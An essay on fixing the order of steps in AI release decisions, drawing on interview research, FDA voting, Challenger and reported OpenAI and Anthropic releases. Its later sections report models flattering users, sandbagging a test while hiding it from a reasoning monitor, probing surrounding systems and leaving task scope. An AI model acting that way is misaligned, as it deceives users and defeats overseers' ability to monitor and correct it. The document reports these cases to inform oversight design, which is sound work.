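Release decisions rely partly on argument, and some people argue better than others. Forced sequencing, which fixes the order of steps, is meant to make the decision depend less on who argues best. There seems to be no published test of it on AI releases, so the evidence comes from job interviews, drug committees, laboratory groups and one famous accident. This evidence supports some parts of the idea much better than others.

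### Four rules

Forced sequencing can include up to four rules:

- The company fixes its criteria before anyone knows the results.
- Reviewers write down their judgements before they discuss them.
- They score separate questions separately, preferably with different people on each.
- Nobody argues for or against the release as a whole until all the scores are in.

The first rule stops an advocate from choosing a criterion because the model passes it. Suppose a company could reasonably use any of five criteria, and a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each one. If the company picks a criterion beforehand, the model has a 10 per cent chance of being approved. If the criteria are independent, letting an advocate pick after seeing the results raises that chance to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, because the model only has to pass one of the five. Real criteria overlap, which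 lowers the figure, though never below 10 per cent.

The other three rules are about how people form opinions. A confident speaker who goes first can pull everyone else's estimates toward their own. Reviewers who are impressed by a model on one question tend to give it the benefit of the doubt on the next. Once they have heard a convincing story about why the release makes sense, they start fitting the remaining evidence into it.

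### Why independence helps, and when it doesn't

Reviewers err in both directions, and if they judge independently, many of their errors cancel out in the average. Let σ² be the variance of each reviewer's error, which measures how widely their estimates scatter. Let ρ be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The sum of n errors has a variance made up of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

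σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If five reviewers make unrelated errors, the variance of their average error is 0.20σ², where σ² is the variance of a single reviewer's error. If they talk first and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ², so their average is about as precise as that of one and a half independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because at that correlation the variance stays above 0.6σ² however many the company appoints.

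Averaging the five reviewers' estimates does not reduce a bias they all took from the same briefing. Suppose each reviewer's estimates scatter independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the briefing leads everyone to underestimate the risk by 8. The expected squared error of their average is 84, with 20 from scatter and 64 from the briefing. Keeping the reviewers apart does not reduce the 64, so the company also has to consider who writes the briefing.

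Even an accurate briefing can make a group's decisions worse if reviewers defer to it. In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) ran a voting experiment in which everyone received private information and also saw an expert opinion that was more accurate than their own. They call hearing the expert a "double-edged sword". In a hypothetical group of five reviewers who are each right 65 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is right about 76 per cent of the time. If they all defer to a briefing that is right 70 per cent of the time, the group is right only 70 per cent of the time, although each reviewer has sensibly followed a source more accurate than their own judgement.

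*When two experts are better than one*, a theoretical analysis that uses shareholder voting as its main example, finds that advice from one expert can make a vote less informative, but advice from two independent experts makes it more informative. When the second expert challenges the first, voters have a reason to investigate for themselves. For a release, this suggests that reviewers might benefit from seeing a counter-case along with the developer's safety case, before they write anything down.

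The formula leaves out the main reason for talking, which is that people learn from each other. If discussion raised the correlation between reviewers' errors from 0 to 0.6, it would have to cut the variance of each reviewer's errors by about 71 per cent for the average to be equally accurate. That is a large cut, but it is possible when one person knows something decisive. Having reviewers write first and talk afterwards is supposed to let them learn from each other while keeping the benefit of independent judgments.

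### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on judgement, developed a procedure of this kind with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, called the Mediating Assessments Protocol (MAP). They describe it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), where they argue that executives judge a factory site or an acquisition much as interviewers judge a job candidate. Both form an early impression that tends to be more coherent than the facts, look for facts that confirm it, and change it slowly.

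Their main example is a board deciding whether to buy another company:

1. The team investigating the deal identifies the topics that matter, such as hidden liabilities, cost savings and the fit between the two companies' cultures.
2. It writes a chapter on each topic and ends the chapter with a rating. The rating says how strongly the evidence in that chapter argues for or against the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is.
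3. The board takes the chapters in order. Members first consider each rating alone and then decide as a group whether to accept or amend it.
4. Members make no general comments about the deal until they have finished all the ratings.
5. The board looks at all the ratings together, discusses the deal as a whole, and votes.

The order has two exceptions. A deal-breaking fact, such as accounting fraud, ends the discussion at once, and the board takes make-or-break topics first. Kahneman and his co-authors advise against combining the ratings with fixed weights or a formula, because executives reject them and because experienced people may notice how the topics interact. In a *Washington Post* interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that an essential purpose of MAP was "to delay intuition".

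An AI company could apply MAP to a hosted model by rating its usefulness to would-be weapon makers, its hacking ability, its filters, the security of its weights and its benefits to users. Suppose staff have just watched the model find a serious flaw in hospital software. In an ordinary meeting, the demonstration might make everyone feel better about the whole release. Under MAP, it counts towards the benefits, and perhaps also towards the hacking risk, but the people rating the filters have no reason to consider it. If they rate the filters poorly, anyone who later argues for release has to do so while everyone can see that rating.

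MAP is weaker than a capability threshold, though. It fixes the questions in advance but not the pass mark, so the board can approve a release despite bad ratings. The article also recommends rating on a relative scale. A venture capital firm that used the method compared each founder with dozens of others it had met. That works for an investor who wants the best of many candidates, but a model's filters may be better than 80 per cent of earlier filters and still be inadequate. A release procedure would need an absolute standard as well.

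A safety case also conflicts with the venture capital firm's procedure because it opens with its conclusion, while the firm bans summaries that argue for an investment until its partners have reviewed every rating. Reviewers could avoid this by scoring the test results and the safeguards before reading the full argument.

Kahneman and colleagues support MAP with the experience of the venture capital firm, whose members said that it saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. But these members chose the method and like it, and Kahneman and colleagues concede that quantitative effects "will take years to assess". The evidence on job interviews, which gave Kahneman the idea for MAP, is better.

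### Job interviews

In 1956, as an officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman found that interviewers' overall impressions were poor predictors of recruits' performance. He had interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old impressions had. An interviewer's intuitive judgement was also useful if made after the scoring, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

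Later research supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives revised estimates, first published in 2022, of how well different hiring methods predict job performance. Structured interviews have an average correlation of 0.42 with performance, the highest of any method listed, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. The standard earlier figures, from 1998, were 0.51 and 0.38. Both were too high, mostly because researchers had applied a large statistical correction to studies that didn't need it. The revision increased the advantage of structured interviews from 0.13 to 0.23.

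Results vary a lot around these averages. In about one setting in ten, the correlation for structured interviews would be below 0.18, slightly worse than the average for unstructured interviews, so a company can't assume that every set of headings and scores will help.

Hiring interviews resemble release decisions only moderately. In both, people reduce a mass of evidence to a yes or no, and early impressions can mislead them. But an interviewer sees many candidates for similar jobs, and the employer finds out within a year or two how those it hired turned out. A frontier developer makes a handful of major releases a year and may never learn that it narrowly escaped a disaster, so it has little chance to find out which of its scores predict anything. Structured interviews also usually differ from unstructured ones in having better questions, the same questions for every candidate, and separate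 scores, so nobody can tell from the overall comparison how much of the gain comes from delaying the verdict.

### How drug committees vote

When the FDA faces a difficult decision on a new drug or medical device, it can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. The committee hears from the company and FDA staff, discusses the evidence, usually for most of a day, and votes on questions such as whether the drug is safe. Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, explaining their votes as they went. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one."

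Since the change, all members have voted at the same time, at first mostly by raising hands and later with electronic buttons. They announce and explain their votes afterwards. The FDA wanted to stop early voters from influencing later ones. It also worried that a member's comments during the vote might change what the question meant. In an AI release, the first reviewer might say "yes, as long as we vet the customers", and the second might then vote on release to vetted customers instead of on the original question.

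| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes, Newham and Midjord | 48% | 29% |
| Unanimous votes, Chan and Markou | 45% | 26% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Drugs that later received their first boxed warning | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |
| Drugs whose boxed warning the FDA later strengthened | 6 of 27 | 14 of 77 |

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Unanimity might have fallen because the later drugs divided opinion more, rather than because members could no longer copy one another. Newham and Midjord therefore built a model in which some members vote only on their own assessment and others also consider earlier votes. They used the simultaneous votes to estimate how much members agreed when copying was impossible, and the order of the sequential votes to estimate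 how much of the extra agreement came from copying.

One study estimates that about half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9 per cent of sequential votes, or roughly one on a committee of eleven, were actually of this kind, because earlier votes often agreed with what the member already thought. Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones, at 55 against 38 per cent. In the study's model, simultaneous voting makes the committee more likely to be right, especially when members have imprecise information, as reviewers of frontier models usually do.

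Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou think that copying is only part of the explanation. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, they examined transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and measured how widely the words in each discussion ranged in meaning. After the reform, the discussions became more varied, members shared the speaking time more equally, and the proportion of questions addressed to a fellow member by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent. They suggest that someone who expects to hear other people's votes and reasons before voting can sit quietly through the discussion, while someone who will vote without hearing them has to find out what the others know. They estimate that the richer discussion accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity.

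This account is compatible with Newham and Midjord's. If it is right, a voting rule can improve the debate before the vote, and the reform may work more by giving quiet people a reason to ask questions than by restraining talkative people.

The evidence that the committees made better decisions is mixed. The FDA and the companies took 5 of the 145 later drugs off the market, whereas the earlier withdrawal rate would have meant about 12. The committees recommended approval slightly more often than before, for 72 per cent of drugs instead of 67, so the drop was not simply due to greater caution. However, newer drugs have had less time for problems to emerge. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the fall in first boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind of label warning) remained clear. The fall in withdrawals was no longer statistically reliable, and the estimate for strengthened warnings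 was a rise, with a very wide margin of error.

All the committees also switched at once, so none kept voting in turn to serve as a comparison. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) reports that the Vioxx scandal had put the committees under heavy criticism, and that the FDA tightened its rules on members' financial ties to drug companies at around the same time. Chan and Markou adjusted for those ties and got similar results for unanimity and discussion when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change. I think this is good evidence that blind voting improves discussion, and suggestive evidence that it prevents bad approvals.

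The drug committees are the closest available parallel to a release decision. Experts read a long technical file and answer yes or no, and a mistake can kill people. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the committees only advise. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* found that between 2008 and 2015 the FDA departed from their advice 22 per cent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more cautious than the committee. According to Chan and Markou, the FDA follows unanimous advice about 97 per cent of the time. Unanimity is therefore dangerous when members reach it by copying one another, because the person who decides will rarely question it.

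The biggest difference is that the committee members don't work for the drug company. At an AI developer, the people whose product is under review may influence the internal reviewers' promotions. Asking reviewers to write down their judgements doesn't protect them if they are afraid to write what they think. Urfalino and Costa cite Jeremy Bentham's view that voting should generally be open, so that voters answer to public opinion, except where openness puts them at the mercy of particular interests. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, which combines theory with an experiment, finds that public votes lead to better decisions when members' biases are large and secret votes do better otherwise. A company could compromise by showing the board each reviewer's name and judgement but giving the product team only the totals.

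The reform also leaves one of the four rules, writing down judgements before the discussion, largely untested. FDA members discuss the evidence first and vote blind afterwards, so their experience mainly supports a blind final vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes on one FDA device panel from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even in meetings where everyone voted at once. Simple copying does not easily explain this, since people who copied earlier speakers would tend to join the majority. But the result suggests that speaking order can matter even when nobody sees anyone else's vote, which hints that writing down judgements beforehand may matter too.

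### Information that only one person has

Writing verdicts first can also go wrong. Suppose three reviewers all know two reasons for releasing a model, its low test scores and its good filters. Each also knows one reason against release that the others don't. The tester knows that the tests ended early, the security engineer knows that a contractor can still copy the weights, and the policy lead knows that a customer plans to connect the model to laboratory equipment. Each sees two reasons for release and one against, and writes "release". The company has three independent judgements in favour, though the reviewers together know two reasons for release and three against.

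Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies and found that groups mentioned far more of the information everyone already had than of the information only one member had. These groups were also eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

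In these experiments, the researchers build in a right answer and give the facts to participants who have often never met. A real review team has no built-in answer and isn't handed the facts, but its members know who is responsible for what. Still, frontier developers split their knowledge between testing, security, policy and product staff, so they face much the same basic problem.

Reviewers can avoid the mistake by first listing the facts they think the others may not know, and scoring only the questions they have studied. The group then sees the three objections before anyone has committed to a verdict, which matters because people defend positions they have put their names to. MAP comes fairly close to this, because its ratings cover single topics and the overall judgement comes last. Asking everyone only for a written yes or no before the meeting would make the mistake harder to correct.

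### Appointed critics and real dissenters

Some companies might prefer to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. In a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) found that this led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone.

A person who really disagrees seems to be more useful than someone assigned to argue the other side. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups containing a real dissenter with groups in which someone played the dissenter in one of three ways. The real dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the role-players did. A likely reason is that colleagues can discount an objection if they know the speaker was assigned to make it.

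Both results come from laboratory tasks, with much less at stake than a product launch. They are useful here, though they bear only indirectly on the order of steps. A company can't order an employee to have sincere doubts, but it can find out with little effort who already has them by collecting private written judgements. If nobody has any, the company can still appoint a critic, preferably from outside.

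### The Challenger teleconference

Written judgements and signatures did not prevent the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It had passed NASA's formal Flight Readiness Review, in which contractors and managers certified level by level that their part of the shuttle was ready. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA. They feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints too stiff to keep hot gas in. Thiokol recommended in writing against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any previous flight.

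NASA managers attacked the reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer in private. During the break of about half an hour, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the new version, and one of the managers signed it and faxed it to NASA. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, and all seven people on board died.

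The engineers had done roughly what the second rule requires by putting their judgement in writing before the argument began, but it was reversed the same evening. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the first recommendation or that the engineers still objected. A requirement to treat the reversal as an override, and to send both versions with the reasons to the person making the final decision, would have helped more than requiring another signature.

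Other parts of sequencing might have helped more. NASA had no agreed minimum temperature for the joints, so people argued about the criterion and the launch at the same time. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later said they had been asked to prove that it was unsafe to launch, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. The engineers also concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, and since one of these had taken place in warm weather, cold did not look decisive. The commission counted all the flights and found O-ring damage on three of the 20 at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If somebody had asked separately whether cold made damage more likely, and had the question answered from the full record before anyone discussed the launch, the pattern would have been hard to miss.

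This is one case, and everyone now reads it knowing how it ended. NASA had also flown safely despite earlier worries about the same joints, which no doubt made its managers more willing to keep flying. But the setting closely resembles a frontier release. There was a launch date, an important customer, a specific technical doubt and not much data, and the company's managers outranked the people who understood the problem.

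### When an AI system argues the case

AI systems may now be more persuasive than the people whose influence these procedures were designed to limit. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

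The experiment on charitable giving shows that AI can be very persuasive in general, but not how far it would sway an expert reading a technical file. A release reviewer has test results to check, colleagues to ask and possibly several days to think. Experts could still be swayed, particularly on questions outside their own field, where they have to judge an argument largely by how good it sounds.

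A fixed order of steps protects less against a persuasive AI system than against a persuasive colleague, because reviewers have often seen the system's work before they write down a judgement. Staff may use it to summarise the test results, draft the safety case and answer reviewers' questions. If five reviewers who have never spoken to each other rely on summaries from the same model, they will look independent, but any slant in the summaries will bias them all in the same way, and averaging their judgements won't remove it. The problem is worse if the summaries come from the model under review or a closely related model, which might have the same blind spots or, in the worst case, an aim of its own.

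Companies can deal with some of this through the order in which reviewers see the material. Reviewers could score a random sample of the raw test transcripts before they read any summary, much as the European code requires random samples in a Model Report. A different developer's model could then help an independent team write the counter-case, which would at least reduce the advantage of whoever has the better writing tool. This could also give reviewers too much to read, so it would be sensible to limit the length of both documents.

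### The case for listening to advocates

Advocates can also improve a release decision. The person who argues hardest for a release may have spent a year with the model and know things that no test measures. If an engineer finds a flaw in a hacking test, the company needs to hear about it, even if the engineer wants the release to go ahead. Similarly, a reviewer who knows little biology does well to defer to one who knows a lot, but under a strict rule of independence their votes count equally.

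Advocates may also argue for caution. Frances Kelsey, who held up thalidomide at the FDA, was in effect an advocate of delay. So were Boisjoly and his colleagues, who lost to people with more authority. A rule that kept all general argument out of the early stages would have restrained these engineers as much as the managers, and it might have hurt them more, since the managers could make their case simply by pointing to the schedule.

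A fixed order can accommodate most of this if it controls when people argue but leaves them free to say what they know. The engineer's discovery about the hacking test concerns one question, so it belongs in the discussion of that question, with a dated note that it arrived after the score. MAP also allows a decisive fact to interrupt the order. The rules should keep general speeches about why the release is a good or bad idea out of the early stages. An advocate with good evidence loses little by waiting, and less than one who relies mainly on confidence or rank.

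Whoever designs the sequence also has influence, because they choose the questions, decide which are decisive, and write the first draft of each rating. A clever advocate who understands the procedure will try to shape these choices months before the meeting, when fewer people are watching. Publishing the questions early makes this harder but can't rule it out.

### Which parts have direct support

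Blind simultaneous voting has the best support because the FDA's committees are real experts making similar decisions, although the evidence that it improved their decisions is weaker than the evidence that it changed their discussions. Scoring separate questions before reaching a verdict has strong support in hiring. Applying it to model releases is a reasonable analogy, but the research on interviews doesn't isolate the effect of delaying the verdict. For strategic decisions, the only evidence so far is the impressions of people who use MAP.

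The argument for having reviewers write before they talk rests mainly on the variance formula. The mathematics is certain, but the size of the benefit is a guess because nobody has published the correlation between release reviewers' errors. Research on hidden profiles gives a good reason to collect facts and partial scores at that stage instead of verdicts. The argument for fixing the criteria before seeing the results rests on logic and on the Challenger case. The logic is so simple that it probably deserves more confidence than the lack of experiments suggests.

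The studies of interviews and voting measured accuracy, agreement or the variety of a discussion. None measured how the order of steps affects a skilled advocate's influence. A company could test this directly by giving several panels the same file on an old model whose release proved to be a mistake, and having the same skilled advocate argue for releasing it. Only the point at which the advocate speaks would differ between panels.

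## What happened when real releases were put to the test?

Short of an experiment, the best evidence of how these procedures work is the record of actual releases. Most of that record concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies published documents about some decisions at the time. Evidence about the others comes from reporters' interviews with insiders, or from testimony given years later in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

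### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

In 2021 OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and builds products on its models. According to Microsoft, the companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into another product. Microsoft says the board reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4.

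In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to that account, OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, and users did not know about it. In 2024 Microsoft first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. It then corrected itself, saying that small trials had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand. Because Microsoft admitted this, the bypass is better established than most of what witnesses later said about the board.

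OpenAI's own directors seem to have found out about the Indian test late. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman failed to tell them about it. It also says that in the winter of 2022 he told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but that the director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one. These claims rest on insiders' accounts. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations in one press report about the Indian test and Altman's later firing.

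TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian test among the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in November 2023. OpenAI hired a law firm to review the firing, and announced in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not been the reason. Courthouse News reports that at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, cited the Indian test as a sign that the company was not upholding its safety processes. When questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was still better than that of Musk's own AI company.

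A second dispute is whether the board had to review a later model at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, citing the New Yorker. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters reports that she said Altman's statement was false and describes it as a lie, while Futurism's *Under Oath* says only that it was incorrect. Altman might have misunderstood his lawyers, and Murati's testimony alone can't rule that out.

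The accounts also differ on what happened next. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reports. In Murati's account, she checked with the head of the legal department, found that his answer did not match Altman's, and had the model reviewed as a precaution. A lawyer's contention isn't evidence, and Musk runs a competitor. If Murati is right, the procedure was followed only because one executive made a check that no rule required. A rule that exemptions must be in writing, with the lawyer's name on them, would have settled at once whether the model was exempt.

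### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the source for most of what outsiders know about the decision to release the update.

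Before such an update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had expert staff try the model by hand, checked for serious dangers, and gave the new version to a small number of users. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI did not formally treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. The frameworks for catastrophic risk did not help either, because they address harms on the scale of a thousand deaths, and sycophancy is far less severe.

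The automated results for OpenAI's update looked good, and users in the trial liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody could quantify that impression, and OpenAI chose to launch. It has not named the people who were for or against launching. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, finished about a day later, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

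The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped make the model sycophantic. The trial then measured whether users liked the result. People tend to like flattery, so the favourable result was weak evidence that the update was good. The testers' unease was vague, but they were judging something other than whether users liked the model.

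OpenAI then changed its criteria, promising to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a qualitative judgement and user trials look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing and give feedback. These changes give people more discretion, which leaves more room for persuasion. But in this case those who wanted to launch had the better argument on paper, and relying only on the numbers would have led to the same mistake.

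### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its policy still required staff to prove that a model could keep the weaker safeguards. If they couldn't, Anthropic had to apply the stronger ASL-3 protections and test the model again to confirm that it did not need the level above ASL-3.

In one of Anthropic's trials, people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had help from Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but that it could not rule this out the way it had for every earlier model. It did rule out a need for the level above ASL-3.

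There is no public record of anyone inside Anthropic arguing against the decision, which the policy assigned to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic released the model with filters meant to block help with biological and similar weapons, and with tighter security around its weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the weaker protections.

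The rule about uncertainty appears to have changed what Anthropic did. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the company could have released Opus 4 with the old safeguards and cited the same trial as justification. The decision was also easier because the stronger safeguards were nearly ready, so Anthropic could follow its rule without delaying the launch.

Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet shortly before it released the first model that needed it. The version of the policy in force took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out then that ASL-3 no longer required protection against theft by employees who had access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic described the change as minor, but Greenblatt doubted this because outsiders did not know how many employees had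 such access. The change may have been minor, and a company may have good reasons to correct a badly written standard.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's policy contained no threshold for hacking that would have made the company hold back Claude Mythos Preview. The 2025 edition only listed cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing, and said the company might consider tiered access or phased releases for models that were good at them.

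On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its model Mythos Preview to the public. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to about a dozen large technology and finance organisations, and to some 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before similar models became common. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card (the report that a developer publishes with a release) that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict access.

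The company restricted this release even though no written rule required it to. That reflects well on the people who made the decision, but it is poor evidence for written procedures, because different managers could have released the model to everyone without breaking any commitment. A restricted launch can also benefit a company by advertising how capable the model is.

Limiting the number of customers did not fully control who used the model. Later that month Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Enforcing limits on who may use a model therefore also depends on the security of every organisation that receives it.

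### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published far more about Astra than about any earlier release in this group. Its written test for the Critical level of hacking ability has two conditions, and a model reaches the level if it meets either:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every degree of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

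OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became known after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

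In the most important trials, which used real products, experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal defences, so they asked it to attack the official release, and it broke into that after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

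Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI read its criterion cautiously and applied the Critical label, though someone who wanted to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's results and argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems.

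#### Safeguards written for one model

The Critical label did not determine whether the model could be released, because OpenAI had never specified what safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set them out two days before the launch. The safeguards had to stop malicious users from drawing out the model's most dangerous abilities, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model took by itself. By then, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, held back one large run until 28 August, and delayed parts of the release.

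OpenAI also set stricter conditions for staff to use Astra, in effect treating internal use as a release. It introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, restricted access at first, and paused any work that did not comply.

The main safeguard for outside users was to give different people different versions of the service. Under the standard settings, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack. With Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted security workers, it completed 92 per cent. Even with that setting, it fully completed only 3.5 per cent of the requests in a separate test of advanced hacking. At launch, a small group of testers got access for advanced security work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the general version first, with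 paying customers to follow "in the coming days". This left the first group little time to find problems.

#### The evidence against release

OpenAI also published contrary evidence. Its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary released on launch day, said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning, the monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra tried this of its own accord, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

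This matters most for biology, where OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the Critical level because it scored below the pass marks on four tests. A model that deliberately did badly could produce the same scores. OpenAI does not expect that Astra did this, because it behaved well elsewhere. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

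The UK's AI Security Institute added to the concern when it found that Astra followed instructions about the content of its own reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, up from 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it had too little time to finish testing the model as an agent.

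#### Who decided

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already made a general case for wide release. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they wrote that the future would be safer if many people held the power of AI and society built up its resilience. They compared this with seat belts and better roads, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving. In July, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to give its reviewers more power, recommending in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the company remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

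OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient after receiving a recommendation from that group and an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI published a summary of the report, but readers can't tell whether any member of the group dissented. The group only advises, but the board's Safety and Security Committee could have delayed the release until safety concerns were resolved, a power that OpenAI (2025) described in an update on its voluntary commitments.

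In mid-August, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This may have made no difference to the quality of the tests, but responsibility for them changed hands less than three weeks before OpenAI released the first model at its highest level of danger.

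### GPT-6.1 Astra

Much less is public about the next model. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to that report and ITPro, OpenAI shelved the model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

That same month, OpenAI had claimed that one of GPT-6 Astra's main improvements was staying within its authorised scope. If the successor did worse, then good behaviour in one version is a poor guide to behaviour in the next, which supports testing every version separately.

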